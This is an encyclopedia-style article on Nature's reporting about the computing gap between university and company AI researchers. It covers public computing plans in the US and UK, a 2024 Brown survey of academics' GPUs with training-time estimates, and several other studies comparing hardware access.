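# Nature's coverage of the computing gap between academic and industry AI research

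## Industry's lead in AI research and the first public computing plans, to 2023

*Nature* is a British weekly journal, founded in 1869, that publishes science journalism and opinion alongside research papers. In the 2020s its reporters began examining whether university researchers still have the computers they need to study the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or whether only companies do. The compute gap is the difference between the computing power available to academic researchers and that available to company researchers. The American and British governments have tried to narrow it with publicly funded computing, and *Nature* has covered those efforts too. The debate began before the journal's main articles on it, which date from 2024.

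### Compute and the stages of training

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally built to draw images for video games. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. GPUs suit AI because a model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on examples.

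Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It produces a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10²² operations. A GPU that sustained 150 trillion operations a second would need nearly nine years. Researchers measure this work in GPU-days, the number of GPUs multiplied by the days they run. Four GPUs running for 18 days use 72 GPU-days, while the 7-billion-parameter model would need roughly 3,200.

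Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data, takes far less computing. With 10 million tokens, the same model on the same chip would need about 47 minutes. Analysing a finished model can take even less, since the researcher may only have to run it and record what happens inside. However, a large model may not fit in one chip's memory, and a company may keep its parameters private. Pre-training also requires engineers to split the model across many chips, move data quickly between them and repair the failures that interrupt long runs, and few university groups employ such engineers. The generation of chip matters as well as the number. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, are data-centre GPUs that differ in speed, and the H100 was the newest that a 2024 survey of academics asked about.

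### What *Nature* publishes

*Nature* publishes journalism, outside opinion and research, which carry different authority. Journalists write its news, news features, career features and technology pieces. *Analysis of science journalism reveals gender and regional disparities in coverage* counts 16,080 such articles on the journal's website from 2005 to 2020. Editors check news stories, but the stories are not peer reviewed, and their claims are only as reliable as the studies and people they rely on. Outside authors write Comment articles to argue a case.

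The journal also runs themed supplements, and sponsors pay for some of this material. Its publisher, Springer Nature, states in its *Editorial policies* that commercial staff may not interfere in editorial decisions. The journal vets research papers most strictly. Editors reject most of them before review, send the rest to specialists and publish fewer than 8% of submissions. Coverage of a preprint in the news pages does not mean that it has passed this process. This account of *Nature*'s news articles draws on library records, on works that cite the articles and on the studies they covered, not on the articles' full text.

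### How companies pulled ahead

Until 2012 most AI researchers used the same general-purpose processors and competed on the quality of their algorithms. That year AlexNet, a model trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a method that few had expected to work so well. Researchers widely adopted deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and the compute it required grew quickly. In *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. At the pace of Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in chips, it would have risen sevenfold.

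In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) asked who gained from the change. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019, and treated the 2012 ImageNet result as a natural experiment. Ten of the conferences were on AI, and the other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had affected much less. They used those 47 to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences without the ImageNet result. They measured the effect as the difference between the actual count and this estimate, in papers per conference per year.

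| Group | Every paper with an author from the group counts as one | Credit divided among authors and affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

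In the second column, where co-authors share the credit, every group of universities below the top 50 loses ground. Much of the elite universities' gain came from papers written with companies. Papers written by firms alone rose by about 8 per conference per year, while papers that firms wrote with universities rose by about 41, of which some 26 had an author from a top-50 university. The "compute divide", as Ahmed and Wahed named it, is therefore between large firms and universities outside the elite, rather than between industry and academia as a whole.

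Their evidence that the shift happened is good. The effect disappeared when they moved the assumed date of the shock back to 2009, or replaced the AI conferences with software engineering ones. University rankings from 2011, which the contest could not have influenced, gave similar results. They conceded that they might have overestimated the effect on firms, because companies drawn to AI may have sent fewer papers to the conferences used for comparison.

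The evidence that compute was the cause is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed compared the vocabulary of abstracts from one large AI conference and found that firms and top universities wrote more about GPUs, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older statistical methods and computational cost. They also compared publication counts with OpenAI's yearly estimate of the compute used for the best-known models. In years when the estimate was higher, firms published more and lower-ranked universities published less. But the estimate is a single yearly figure for the whole field, and nobody had measured how much compute any given university owned. Firms also had large private datasets and could pay salaries that universities could not match, and both of these advantages became more important after 2012 as well. Compute was probably part of the explanation, but the study could not determine how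 large a part.

In March 2023 Ahmed and Wahed, now with Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a broader analysis, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, in the journal *Science*. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. They used the number of parameters in a model as a proxy for computing power and found that companies' image-recognition models in 2021 were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones.

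Canadian data provided a more direct measure of the shortage than parameter counts, though for only one country. Academics' demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform had met only 20% of that demand.

Companies came to dominate the building of the largest AI models, but not AI research as a whole. Industry's share of the ten biggest models, as a three-year average, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 standard tests, companies, alone or with universities, held the best score 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, so well over half still had none. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) also attributes almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs to industry, but it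 relies on the same work by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues that supplied the figures on the biggest models in *Science*.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson compared the more than $340 billion that companies worldwide spent on AI in 2021 with $1.5 billion from US government agencies outside defence. A fairer comparison, without the mismatch between global spending and one government's, would still show industry spending more, but by a smaller ratio.

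Thompson told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that academics were being "priced out". Ahmed and his co-authors argued that AI lacks the division of labour found in many fields, where universities do the basic research, companies apply it, and a shortage of industrial equipment on campus does little harm. They noted that Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that companies put it to use almost at once. They also granted that firms give a good deal back, including the free software most academics use to train their models. They wanted academics to have enough capacity to audit companies' models or build alternatives in the public interest, rather than a fixed share of research. That is a more useful test of a public computing scheme than parity with Google.

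### The American plan for a research cloud

The campaign for public computing in the United States began in 2019, before most of this evidence existed. John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who led Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), called for a "National Research Cloud" that would give academics affordable computing and access to government data. They made their case in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), noting that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena. The presidents and provosts of 22 universities had signed a joint letter to the President and Congress, but Li and Etchemendy held it back as the pandemic spread and publicly asked for a task force instead.

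A bill to create a national AI research cloud was before Congress by June. According to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020), its supporters included two of the largest sellers of cloud computing. Critics worried that if the government bought academics time on commercial clouds, public money might strengthen companies whose power already concerned them. Stanford researchers answered in The Hill that AI research was already concentrated in private hands, and that doing nothing would concentrate it further. This was a fair reply to people who wanted no research cloud, but it did not settle whether the government should rent computers or own them.

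Congress ordered the task force through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the U.S. Code dates to 1 January 2021. In June 2021, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, appointed 12 members, equally from government, universities and private organisations. The task force published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. By then the cloud had become the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers shared computing, data and models.

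The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The computing resources would take $2.25 billion of this, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years to keep the equipment current. A separate body would run the service for $55 million to $65 million a year without owning all the hardware. It would use a mix of supercomputers, clusters and cloud services from several providers, which accommodated both sides of the argument about renting. The task force wanted the resource to serve many ordinary users and also to train models that needed a lot of compute.

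Those two aims compete for the same machines, and the budget averaged only about $430 million a year for the whole country. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had spent $1.5 billion on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2019 alone. The plan could have helped many academics who wanted to fine-tune or analyse models, but it could not have let them keep pace with industry in pre-training.

Congress had still not funded the full plan by the autumn. The task force had suggested a pilot that could begin sooner, and President Biden called for one in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot and told it to identify computing, data, software and training resources that federal agencies and companies could contribute (Federal Register, 2023). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that supporters were still seeking money for the full plan from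 Congress.

### The announcements of November 2023

On 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and tripled the funding for its planned AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI research, to £300 million. The government had promised the first £100 million in March, after an independent review of the country's computing recommended such a resource. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* named two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, would receive £225 million and have some 5,000 Nvidia chips, and Dawn, at Cambridge, would have more than 1,000 Intel chips. In *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, the national funding agency, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), promised to increase Britain's small AI supercomputing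 capacity at least thirty-fold.

The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the dangers of advanced models, had priority over academics in using both machines. The United States put more emphasis on opening up research. On 7 November, NSF gathered officials, academics and companies to begin designing the NAIRR pilot, which aimed to advance AI research and widen access to it.

*Nature* covered both countries' plans that month in a news article, "The world's week on AI safety: powerful computing efforts launched to boost research". The link with safety fits the British plan well, given who would use the machines first, and the American one more loosely. The word "launched" in the headline was premature for both. Dawn was due to run by the end of the year and Isambard-AI in the summer of 2024. The American pilot was still being designed, and in December Katie Antypas, the NSF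 official in charge of advanced computing, described it in GovCIO's *NSF to Launch National AI Research Resource Pilot in January* as "a proof-of-concept effort" that would be modest at first. The pilot opened on 24 January 2024, as IPWatchdog's *AI Research Pilot Launched by NSF with USPTO as Partner* (2024) reported, within the 90 days Biden had allowed.

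## Nature's 2024 articles and the survey of academics' GPUs

In the autumn of 2024, after covering governments' plans, *Nature* published two articles on the shortage itself, about two months apart. The first, Brian Owens's *Rage against machine learning driven by profit* (2024), took up four pages of a supplement dated 19 September. MEDLINE, the US government's index of biomedical journals, classes it as news, though its headline expresses an opinion. According to the article's one-line summary, companies spend far more on AI research than academia does, and the technology needs contributions from a broader group to develop well. Owens cited the 2023 *Science* paper by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson on companies' lead in AI, along with two preprints from 2024.

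The second article, Helena Kudiabor's news report "AI's computing gap: academics lack access to powerful chips needed for research", came out in November 2024 and dealt with hardware. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites it alongside a Brown University preprint as evidence that researchers compete intensely for GPUs. That preprint, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), contains the survey that the news report drew on. Seven Brown researchers ran the survey and wrote the paper without *Nature*'s involvement. The preprint appeared in October, a month after Owens's article.

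Khandelwal and colleagues tested the common assumption that academics cannot pre-train models. They asked academics what hardware they had, then estimated how long well-known models would take to train on it. Kudiabor's headline reflects only the survey results, which were discouraging. The estimated training times were much less discouraging.

### What academics had in April 2024

The team publicised its questionnaire for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared by academics at different universities. Fifty people at 35 institutions around the world answered, about 60% of them PhD students. The team asked what one person or project could use, since a department may own a hundred GPUs and still give each student two. Respondents listed the types of GPU available to them and marked how long they could use 1, 2, 4, 8 or more, on a scale from hours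 to indefinitely.

The typical respondent could use four data-centre GPUs, usually A100s, for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had any access to H100s. Many also used cheaper chips. The most popular of these were the RTX 3090, a $1,300 desktop card, and the A6000, a $4,800 workstation card. An A100 cost about $19,000 and had 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 24 for the RTX 3090.

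Of the academics surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing and relied on machines that their institutions owned. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that price is a reason. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while Amazon charged about $650,000 to reserve one for five years. The purchase price leaves out electricity and staff, so the real saving is smaller, but a university that keeps its machines busy would probably still save money by buying. However, it must pay the full purchase price upfront.

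In the survey, 66% of respondents rated their satisfaction with their access to GPUs at 3 out of 5 or lower. Several complained of queues. One had sometimes waited two or three days, and another said waits grew much longer before deadlines. For 41%, the local cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which limits the size of model a researcher can train. Conditions varied widely between places. A respondent in Oman had trouble finding GPUs anywhere in the region, and a professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. In Switzerland, a national programme was about to give universities shared use of 10,000 H100s.

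Most respondents had adapted their research to this hardware. Between 70% and 80% used GPUs to fine-tune models, run finished ones or train small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% did pre-training, on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### How much weight fifty answers can bear

Ten per cent of 50 is five people. Even if the team had drawn its respondents at random, the true share of academics with H100s could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 22%. For a random sample of 50, the usual margin of error on the 66% satisfaction figure is 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 50), or about 13 percentage points, which gives a range from 53% to 79%.

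However, the formula does not account for the fact that these respondents volunteered. People who are short of GPUs have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about GPUs, which would exaggerate the shortage. But academics in inter-university Slack channels probably have better connections than most, and someone who had given up on GPU-heavy research would be unlikely to answer. Those two effects would make the shortage look smaller, and nobody knows whether they outweighed the first.

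Some questions probably had fewer than 50 answers, because no whole number of people out of 50 makes 85%, 41% or 17%. The 17% who pre-trained models were eight or nine people. The 50 respondents came from 35 institutions, so some of those who lacked multi-machine support may have been describing the same cluster.

On the satisfaction question, a score of 1 meant that the respondent could not run most of the experiments they wanted, and a 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to". Khandelwal and colleagues describe the whole 66% as not satisfied, which is too strong for the people who chose 3. A 4 still meant some difficulty with the most expensive experiments, so people above 3 were not necessarily content either. A fairer summary is that about two-thirds of the respondents could not run everything they wanted to, though some of them could run many of their experiments.

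The cloud figure may not reflect how much money was available for cloud computing, because the questionnaire asked for "your monthly budget" and most respondents were students. A student may have no budget while their supervisor has a grant that could pay for cloud time.

The finding of about four GPUs is the most dependable, since respondents were reporting a fact about their equipment. It also agrees with a later study of published papers on foundation models, in which Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs. In 2023, Ji-Ung Lee and colleagues had reported similar discontent among language researchers. But the Brown team surveyed no company researchers, so its results cannot show how wide the compute gap between academia and industry is.

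In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) still cite the survey's figures of four GPUs and 85% without a cloud budget, but do not mention that 50 people answered. The survey was more than two and a half years old when they wrote in November 2026.

### Training times on academic hardware

One reason Khandelwal and colleagues care about pre-training is that it lets researchers test why a model works. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images with text, in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to the way it learned by contrasting matched and mismatched pairs, but more careful experiments later showed that this method mattered less than they had thought. Such experiments require training comparable models from scratch and changing one thing at a time. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that universities are the natural place for this work, but that many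 groups do not attempt it because they consider pre-training too expensive. Academics also know little about what it would cost or how long it would take on their own GPUs, which makes such projects hard to plan and budget for.

The researchers tested nine language and vision models, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs of four types: the RTX 3090, A6000, A100 and H100. For each combination, they found the largest batch of examples that would fit in memory and timed a few training steps on random data. They then multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training to estimate the full training time. The tests covered nearly 3,000 configurations and used about 2,000 GPU-hours.

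The Brown team's main example is Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters whose developers had published their data and methods. The developers trained it on 64 GPUs in 3 days, or 192 GPU-days. The Brown team estimated that the same training would take 41 days on four A100s with standard software settings, or 164 GPU-days. With better settings, the estimate fell to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, so a group with four A100s could train the model if it could keep them for that long.

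Some of the improvements have no drawback for the user. A compiler translates the model's operations into code that suits the chip, specially written routines replace slower standard ones, and the chip ignores some of the least important digits when it multiplies. Other techniques save memory but require extra work. GPUs can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, split the model between them so that none needs a full copy, or move part of it into the computer's ordinary memory. These techniques can also make training faster, because a GPU with more free memory can process more examples at once.

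The best combination is hard to guess. The memory-saving techniques could be combined in up to 22 ways, and for the Pythia models the best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median one. A few hours of testing could therefore save a group weeks. On machines with more than one GPU, 9 of the 20 pairings of Pythia model and GPU type would not run at all with standard settings, but all 20 ran with the best ones. The team ruled out any technique that might change what the model learned, so that the training times would apply to a faithful copy of the original.

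The paper's title comes from a choice between two machines. Four H100s cost about $130,000 and could train Pythia-1B in 8 days, while a desktop computer with two RTX 3090s cost about $4,000 and would need 108 or 109 days. The table gives these and other options at September 2024 prices. Its last column gives the number of training runs each machine could do in five years, the working life the team assumed.

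| Machine | Approximate price | Days to train Pythia-1B | Runs in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 109 | 16 |
| 8 RTX 3090s | $21,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 16 | 114 |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 | 101 |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 | 228 |
| 8 A100s | $160,000 | 9 | 202 |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 | 456 |

Among the data-centre machines, the newer H100s were better value than the A100s. Two H100s slightly outperformed four A100s and cost $25,000 less. Khandelwal and colleagues put the hardware cost of one run at about $600 on H100s and $800 on A100s. By the same method, a run on the desktop computer costs about $250. But comparing three ways of training a model requires at least three runs, which would take 24 days on four H100s and nearly 11 months on the desktop's two RTX 3090s, a delay that would be hard to plan a PhD thesis around.

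The estimated training times are probably too optimistic. The Brown team did not train any of the models to completion and acknowledged that real runs may be slower. Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, allows a rough check. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, close to the paper's own figure of 1.9 × 10²¹. At the A100's maximum rated speed of 310 trillion operations a second, four of them would need between 17 and 18 days. The paper's 18-day estimate therefore requires the chips to run at almost full speed throughout, an assumption the team calls unrealistic elsewhere in the paper. For two RTX 3090s, the same calculation gives about 150 days at full speed, well over the 109 days in the table. If the four A100s ran at half their rated speed, training would take about five weeks, which is feasible for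 a patient group but a long time to hold GPUs that other people are waiting to use.

### A completed run in 2026

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a university can pre-train a model cheaply. The team, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took roughly nine times as much computing as Pythia-1B. Training took 17.6 days on Nvidia RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards. The model came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024, on a set of 15 tests.

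Luo and colleagues estimated that the computing for Puro-2B cost about $6,900. By the same method, they estimated that Meta's Llama-3.2-3B cost more than $1.5 million to train and that reproducing SmolLM3-3B, whose recipe is fully public, would cost $719,000. Both models are larger than Puro-2B, which explains some of the difference. Much of the saving came from changes that the Brown team had excluded because they alter the training itself. Luo and colleagues did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, used a newer method of adjusting the parameters, and ordered much of the data so that higher-rated examples came later.

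The price is lower than what another group would have to spend. It covers only GPU time for the final run, not trial experiments, failed runs, data preparation, networking or salaries. It also assumes a rate of $0.31 an hour for each GPU. Luo and colleagues calculated that rate from their own hardware and electricity costs because Nvidia's licence terms restrict public rental of these cards. By comparison, an A100 rented for $1.79 an hour in August 2026.

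The hardware was also not typical of the academics in the Brown survey. Training began on 24 GPUs and moved to 96, with help from an investment company that supplied computing. The run used 22,514 GPU-hours, which would have taken almost four months on eight of the same cards, even at the same efficiency. The project still showed that a university group could complete a pre-training run of this size without data-centre chips, and its published code and data should make the next attempt easier.

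### The distance to the frontier

A billion parameters is very small by industry's standards. Khandelwal and colleagues stopped at about 7 billion because Pythia-6.9B already needed about a month on eight H100s, the best machine they considered academic. On four A100s it would have taken 170 days. Training time also depends on the amount of data. OLMo-1B, another open model with about a billion parameters, was trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia-1B, so training it on four A100s would take about six months rather than Pythia-1B's 18 days.

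Companies work on a much larger scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* discusses training runs of 10²⁷ operations, more than 500,000 times as many as Pythia-1B required, and cites an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs. Four A100s running at the speed in the Brown benchmark would need about 26,000 years for one such run. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra alone cost almost $200 million in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. That is about 1,500 times the price of the four-H100 machine. Better software settings can make a university's GPUs two or three times as productive, but companies can make the same gain. Allen and Taufer report that the computing used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months.

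## How other studies measure the gap, 2023 to 2026

Other researchers have compared academics with people in industry, which the Brown team did not do. They surveyed both groups, read the hardware details in published papers, and counted supercomputers and AI models. Some found a large gap and others almost none. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured three different things: how much hardware researchers have, whether they feel held back by a lack of it, and who can build the most advanced models.

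### The hardware researchers use

Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, asked people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, what hardware they had. They emailed members of the field's main professional association and advertised on Twitter for 17 days in July 2021. About a quarter of the 312 people who replied worked in industry. Of the 229 who gave the number of GPUs available to them, about 62% had fewer than eight. Together, the 229 had about 11,200 GPUs. Fifteen people had 86% of the total, and the 88% of respondents with the fewest GPUs had less than 10%.

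Researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than academics or employees of small companies did. However, Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two groups, and they attributed industry's apparent advantage to a few extreme outliers. The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the groups were equal. The test compares averages, and a respondent with 3,000 GPUs makes an average very unstable. The sample also had fewer than 80 company researchers, split between large and small firms, so the test could easily have missed a real gap. Lee and colleagues also warned that their respondents did not represent the whole field.

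GPU counts also don't show how fast the GPUs are. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the theoretical top speed of the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams', and about 30% of them had better equipment than the best academic set-ups. Some company teams had hardware no more powerful than academics'. University groups with a company co-author counted as industry teams, so these results partly reflect academics who gained access to hardware through a company.

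Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in foundation-model papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Academic and company papers did not differ clearly in the number of GPUs or in their combined speed. But when the team grouped papers by institution, companies dominated the highest range of computing speed.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, examined 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. It calculated the rated speed of the largest set of GPUs that each paper described.

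| Measure | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that name a GPU model | about 30% | 57% |
| Papers that give both model and number | about 15% | 49% |
| Papers with one or two GPUs, among those that give a number | 49.5% | 35.9% |
| Median rated speed, in trillion operations a second | about 91 | 1,248 |

The 2025 median equals the rated speed of four A100s, the hardware that the typical academic in the Brown survey could use. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. Papers with company authors reported more powerful hardware, even after Chen and colleagues allowed for year, conference and topic. However, rated speed doesn't measure the total computing done, since a team may run eight GPUs for an afternoon or for two months.

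### The machines universities and companies own

Papers show only the hardware used for one project, so they don't show how much an institution has. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined high-performance computing (HPC) at more than 50 American research institutions. It covered systems with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 100 trillion operations a second, and estimated that capacity was growing by about 18% a year in universities, 43% in national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, university capacity would slightly more than double in five years, while industry's would grow about 18-fold.

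The ranking is more reliable than the exact rates. The survey's definition groups NSF-funded national centres with the national laboratories, but Shu and colleagues list Frontera, an NSF-funded machine in Texas that serves scientists nationwide, as a university system. Academics can also apply for time on national machines such as Frontier at Oak Ridge, so the growth of university clusters understates the growth in computing power available to academics. Most of the speeds quoted for university machines come from a test of high-precision scientific arithmetic, while several of the company speeds are for the faster, less precise arithmetic used in AI.

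Pilz, Sanders and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), using data compiled from public sources on about 500 AI supercomputers worldwide that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40% to 80% over the period, while the combined share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year, compared with 1.9 times for public ones.

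Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though they believe the shares are broadly representative. They counted a machine only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, a $7 billion machine with 200,000 GPUs, so a new system needed roughly 2,000 comparable GPUs to qualify. Texas A&M University's planned 760-GPU cluster would have been too small to count, although Shu and colleagues expected it to be among the most powerful AI machines at any North American university. The 80% figure therefore describes the largest machines and leaves out most of the clusters that academics use every day.

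### Whether researchers feel held back

The main contrary evidence comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States between late spring and July 2022 for *Resource Democratization* (2024). They collected about 27,000 addresses from papers in leading journals and conferences, and nearly 4,000 more for people in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial replies. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

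Of the respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

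In the survey by Gelles and colleagues, academics reported spending less money than company researchers on their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years, but using about as many GPU-hours. Gelles and colleagues preferred GPU-hours as a measure, partly because academics who use their university's own machines may report a cost of zero. But they acknowledged that the academics might have had slower chips. The difference in hardware speed that Besiroglu and colleagues found at NeurIPS suggests that similar GPU-hours could hide a large difference in the amount of computing done.

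The survey did find that academics were more likely than industry researchers to report that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years. But they were not significantly more worried that a shortage would limit their future contributions to AI. According to CSET's own report on the survey, most academics also did not cite compute as a major reason they might leave for industry.

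In the AIhub interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita attributed the lack of concern to researchers without much compute having already moved into subfields and projects that did not need it, so that they no longer felt the shortage. They added that more compute might still help the next group of researchers or make new problems solvable. Other answers in the survey support this explanation. Heavy users of compute were more worried than light users, and academics at the upper end of the range were the most worried. One respondent described deliberately choosing projects that a lack of resources would not block. If the explanation is right, low concern partly reflects how well academics have adapted to the gap, so it is poor evidence that the gap is small.

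The survey also took place before the boom in large models. Its last invitations went out in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its questions covered the preceding two to five years. Some respondents asked the government to provide open versions of GPT-3, but few people were publishing on large models yet. Foundation models were the subject of 2% of the conference papers that Hao and colleagues collected from 2022, and 35% of those from 2024. Gelles and colleagues had concluded that the compute shortage affected "a small minority of AI researchers", mainly those working on such models. That minority has since grown much larger, so researchers would probably report more concern about compute if they were asked the same questions today.

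Timing cannot explain everything, because Lee and colleagues had found widespread shortages in a survey a year earlier. Of their respondents, 57% had been unable to run experiments important to a project in the year before the survey because they lacked computing resources. Their survey covered NLP, already one of the more compute-intensive fields, while the CSET sample also included people in robotics and computer vision. Lee and colleagues asked whether a shortage had stopped an important experiment, whereas Gelles and colleagues asked how compute compared with other needs. In the CSET survey, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute, but many considered a lack of people or data a bigger problem.

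Two limitations make the CSET ranking less reliable. The survey's 533 replies amount to fewer than 2% of the addresses on the team's list, and nobody knows how nonrespondents would have answered. The question about important factors also covered only projects that respondents had carried out and considered significant, which excluded any that never began for lack of GPUs.

### Experiments that papers leave out

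The same problem is more serious in studies of published papers. A researcher who expects an experiment to need 64 GPUs but has four will usually choose a different experiment, and the resulting paper will report four GPUs, as if the project had needed no more. The median of four GPUs that Hao and colleagues found therefore shows how much computing researchers published with, not how much they would have used given the choice.

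Surveys can identify some of the work that researchers did not attempt because they lacked compute. In the CSET survey, more than half of respondents had rejected at least one project for this reason in the previous two years, while 43% had never done so. Peer review can also stop work that researchers attempt. Among the language researchers whom Lee and colleagues surveyed, 30% had received requests from reviewers for experiments they could not afford, and most of those thought the criticism unjustified. Hao and colleagues compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only conference in their study that publishes its rejections. Rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average, but the distributions of GPU use were very similar, so a lack of GPUs was probably not a common reason for rejection there.

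Published papers also often leave out computing that was done. Only 16.5% of the papers Hao and colleagues collected stated how many GPUs the research used. To check those statements, the team surveyed 229 first authors between September and December 2024, offering each a $20 gift card, and obtained details of 312 papers. For 140 papers, they had a number from both the paper and its author. The author's number was higher for 46% of these and lower for 15%. Respondents explained that they had left out some experiments, or had used several clusters and described only the main one.

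Some projects also run on hardware that a company controls. As Chen and colleagues point out, a team can send questions to a company's model over the internet and pay for each answer. The team can then publish without mentioning a GPU, even though the work may depend on a great deal of computing.

Chen and colleagues also found that powerful hardware was only weakly related to a paper's influence. Between 2020 and 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for at least 84% of the reported computing capacity but at most 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking among papers on the same topic from the same year. People can therefore write influential papers with modest equipment. But the comparison excludes studies that nobody could afford to run, so more equipment could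 still make a substantial difference to academics.

### Who builds the largest models

The evidence of a gap is much clearer for the models that use the most compute. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable AI models and picked out those in the top quarter for compute among models of the same period. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, while teams made up entirely of company researchers produced about 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest model of its kind from an academic-led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest, even though the team trained it on Oak Ridge's supercomputers. The divide may be narrower in China, where state-sponsored laboratories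 produced several of the large models from outside industry.

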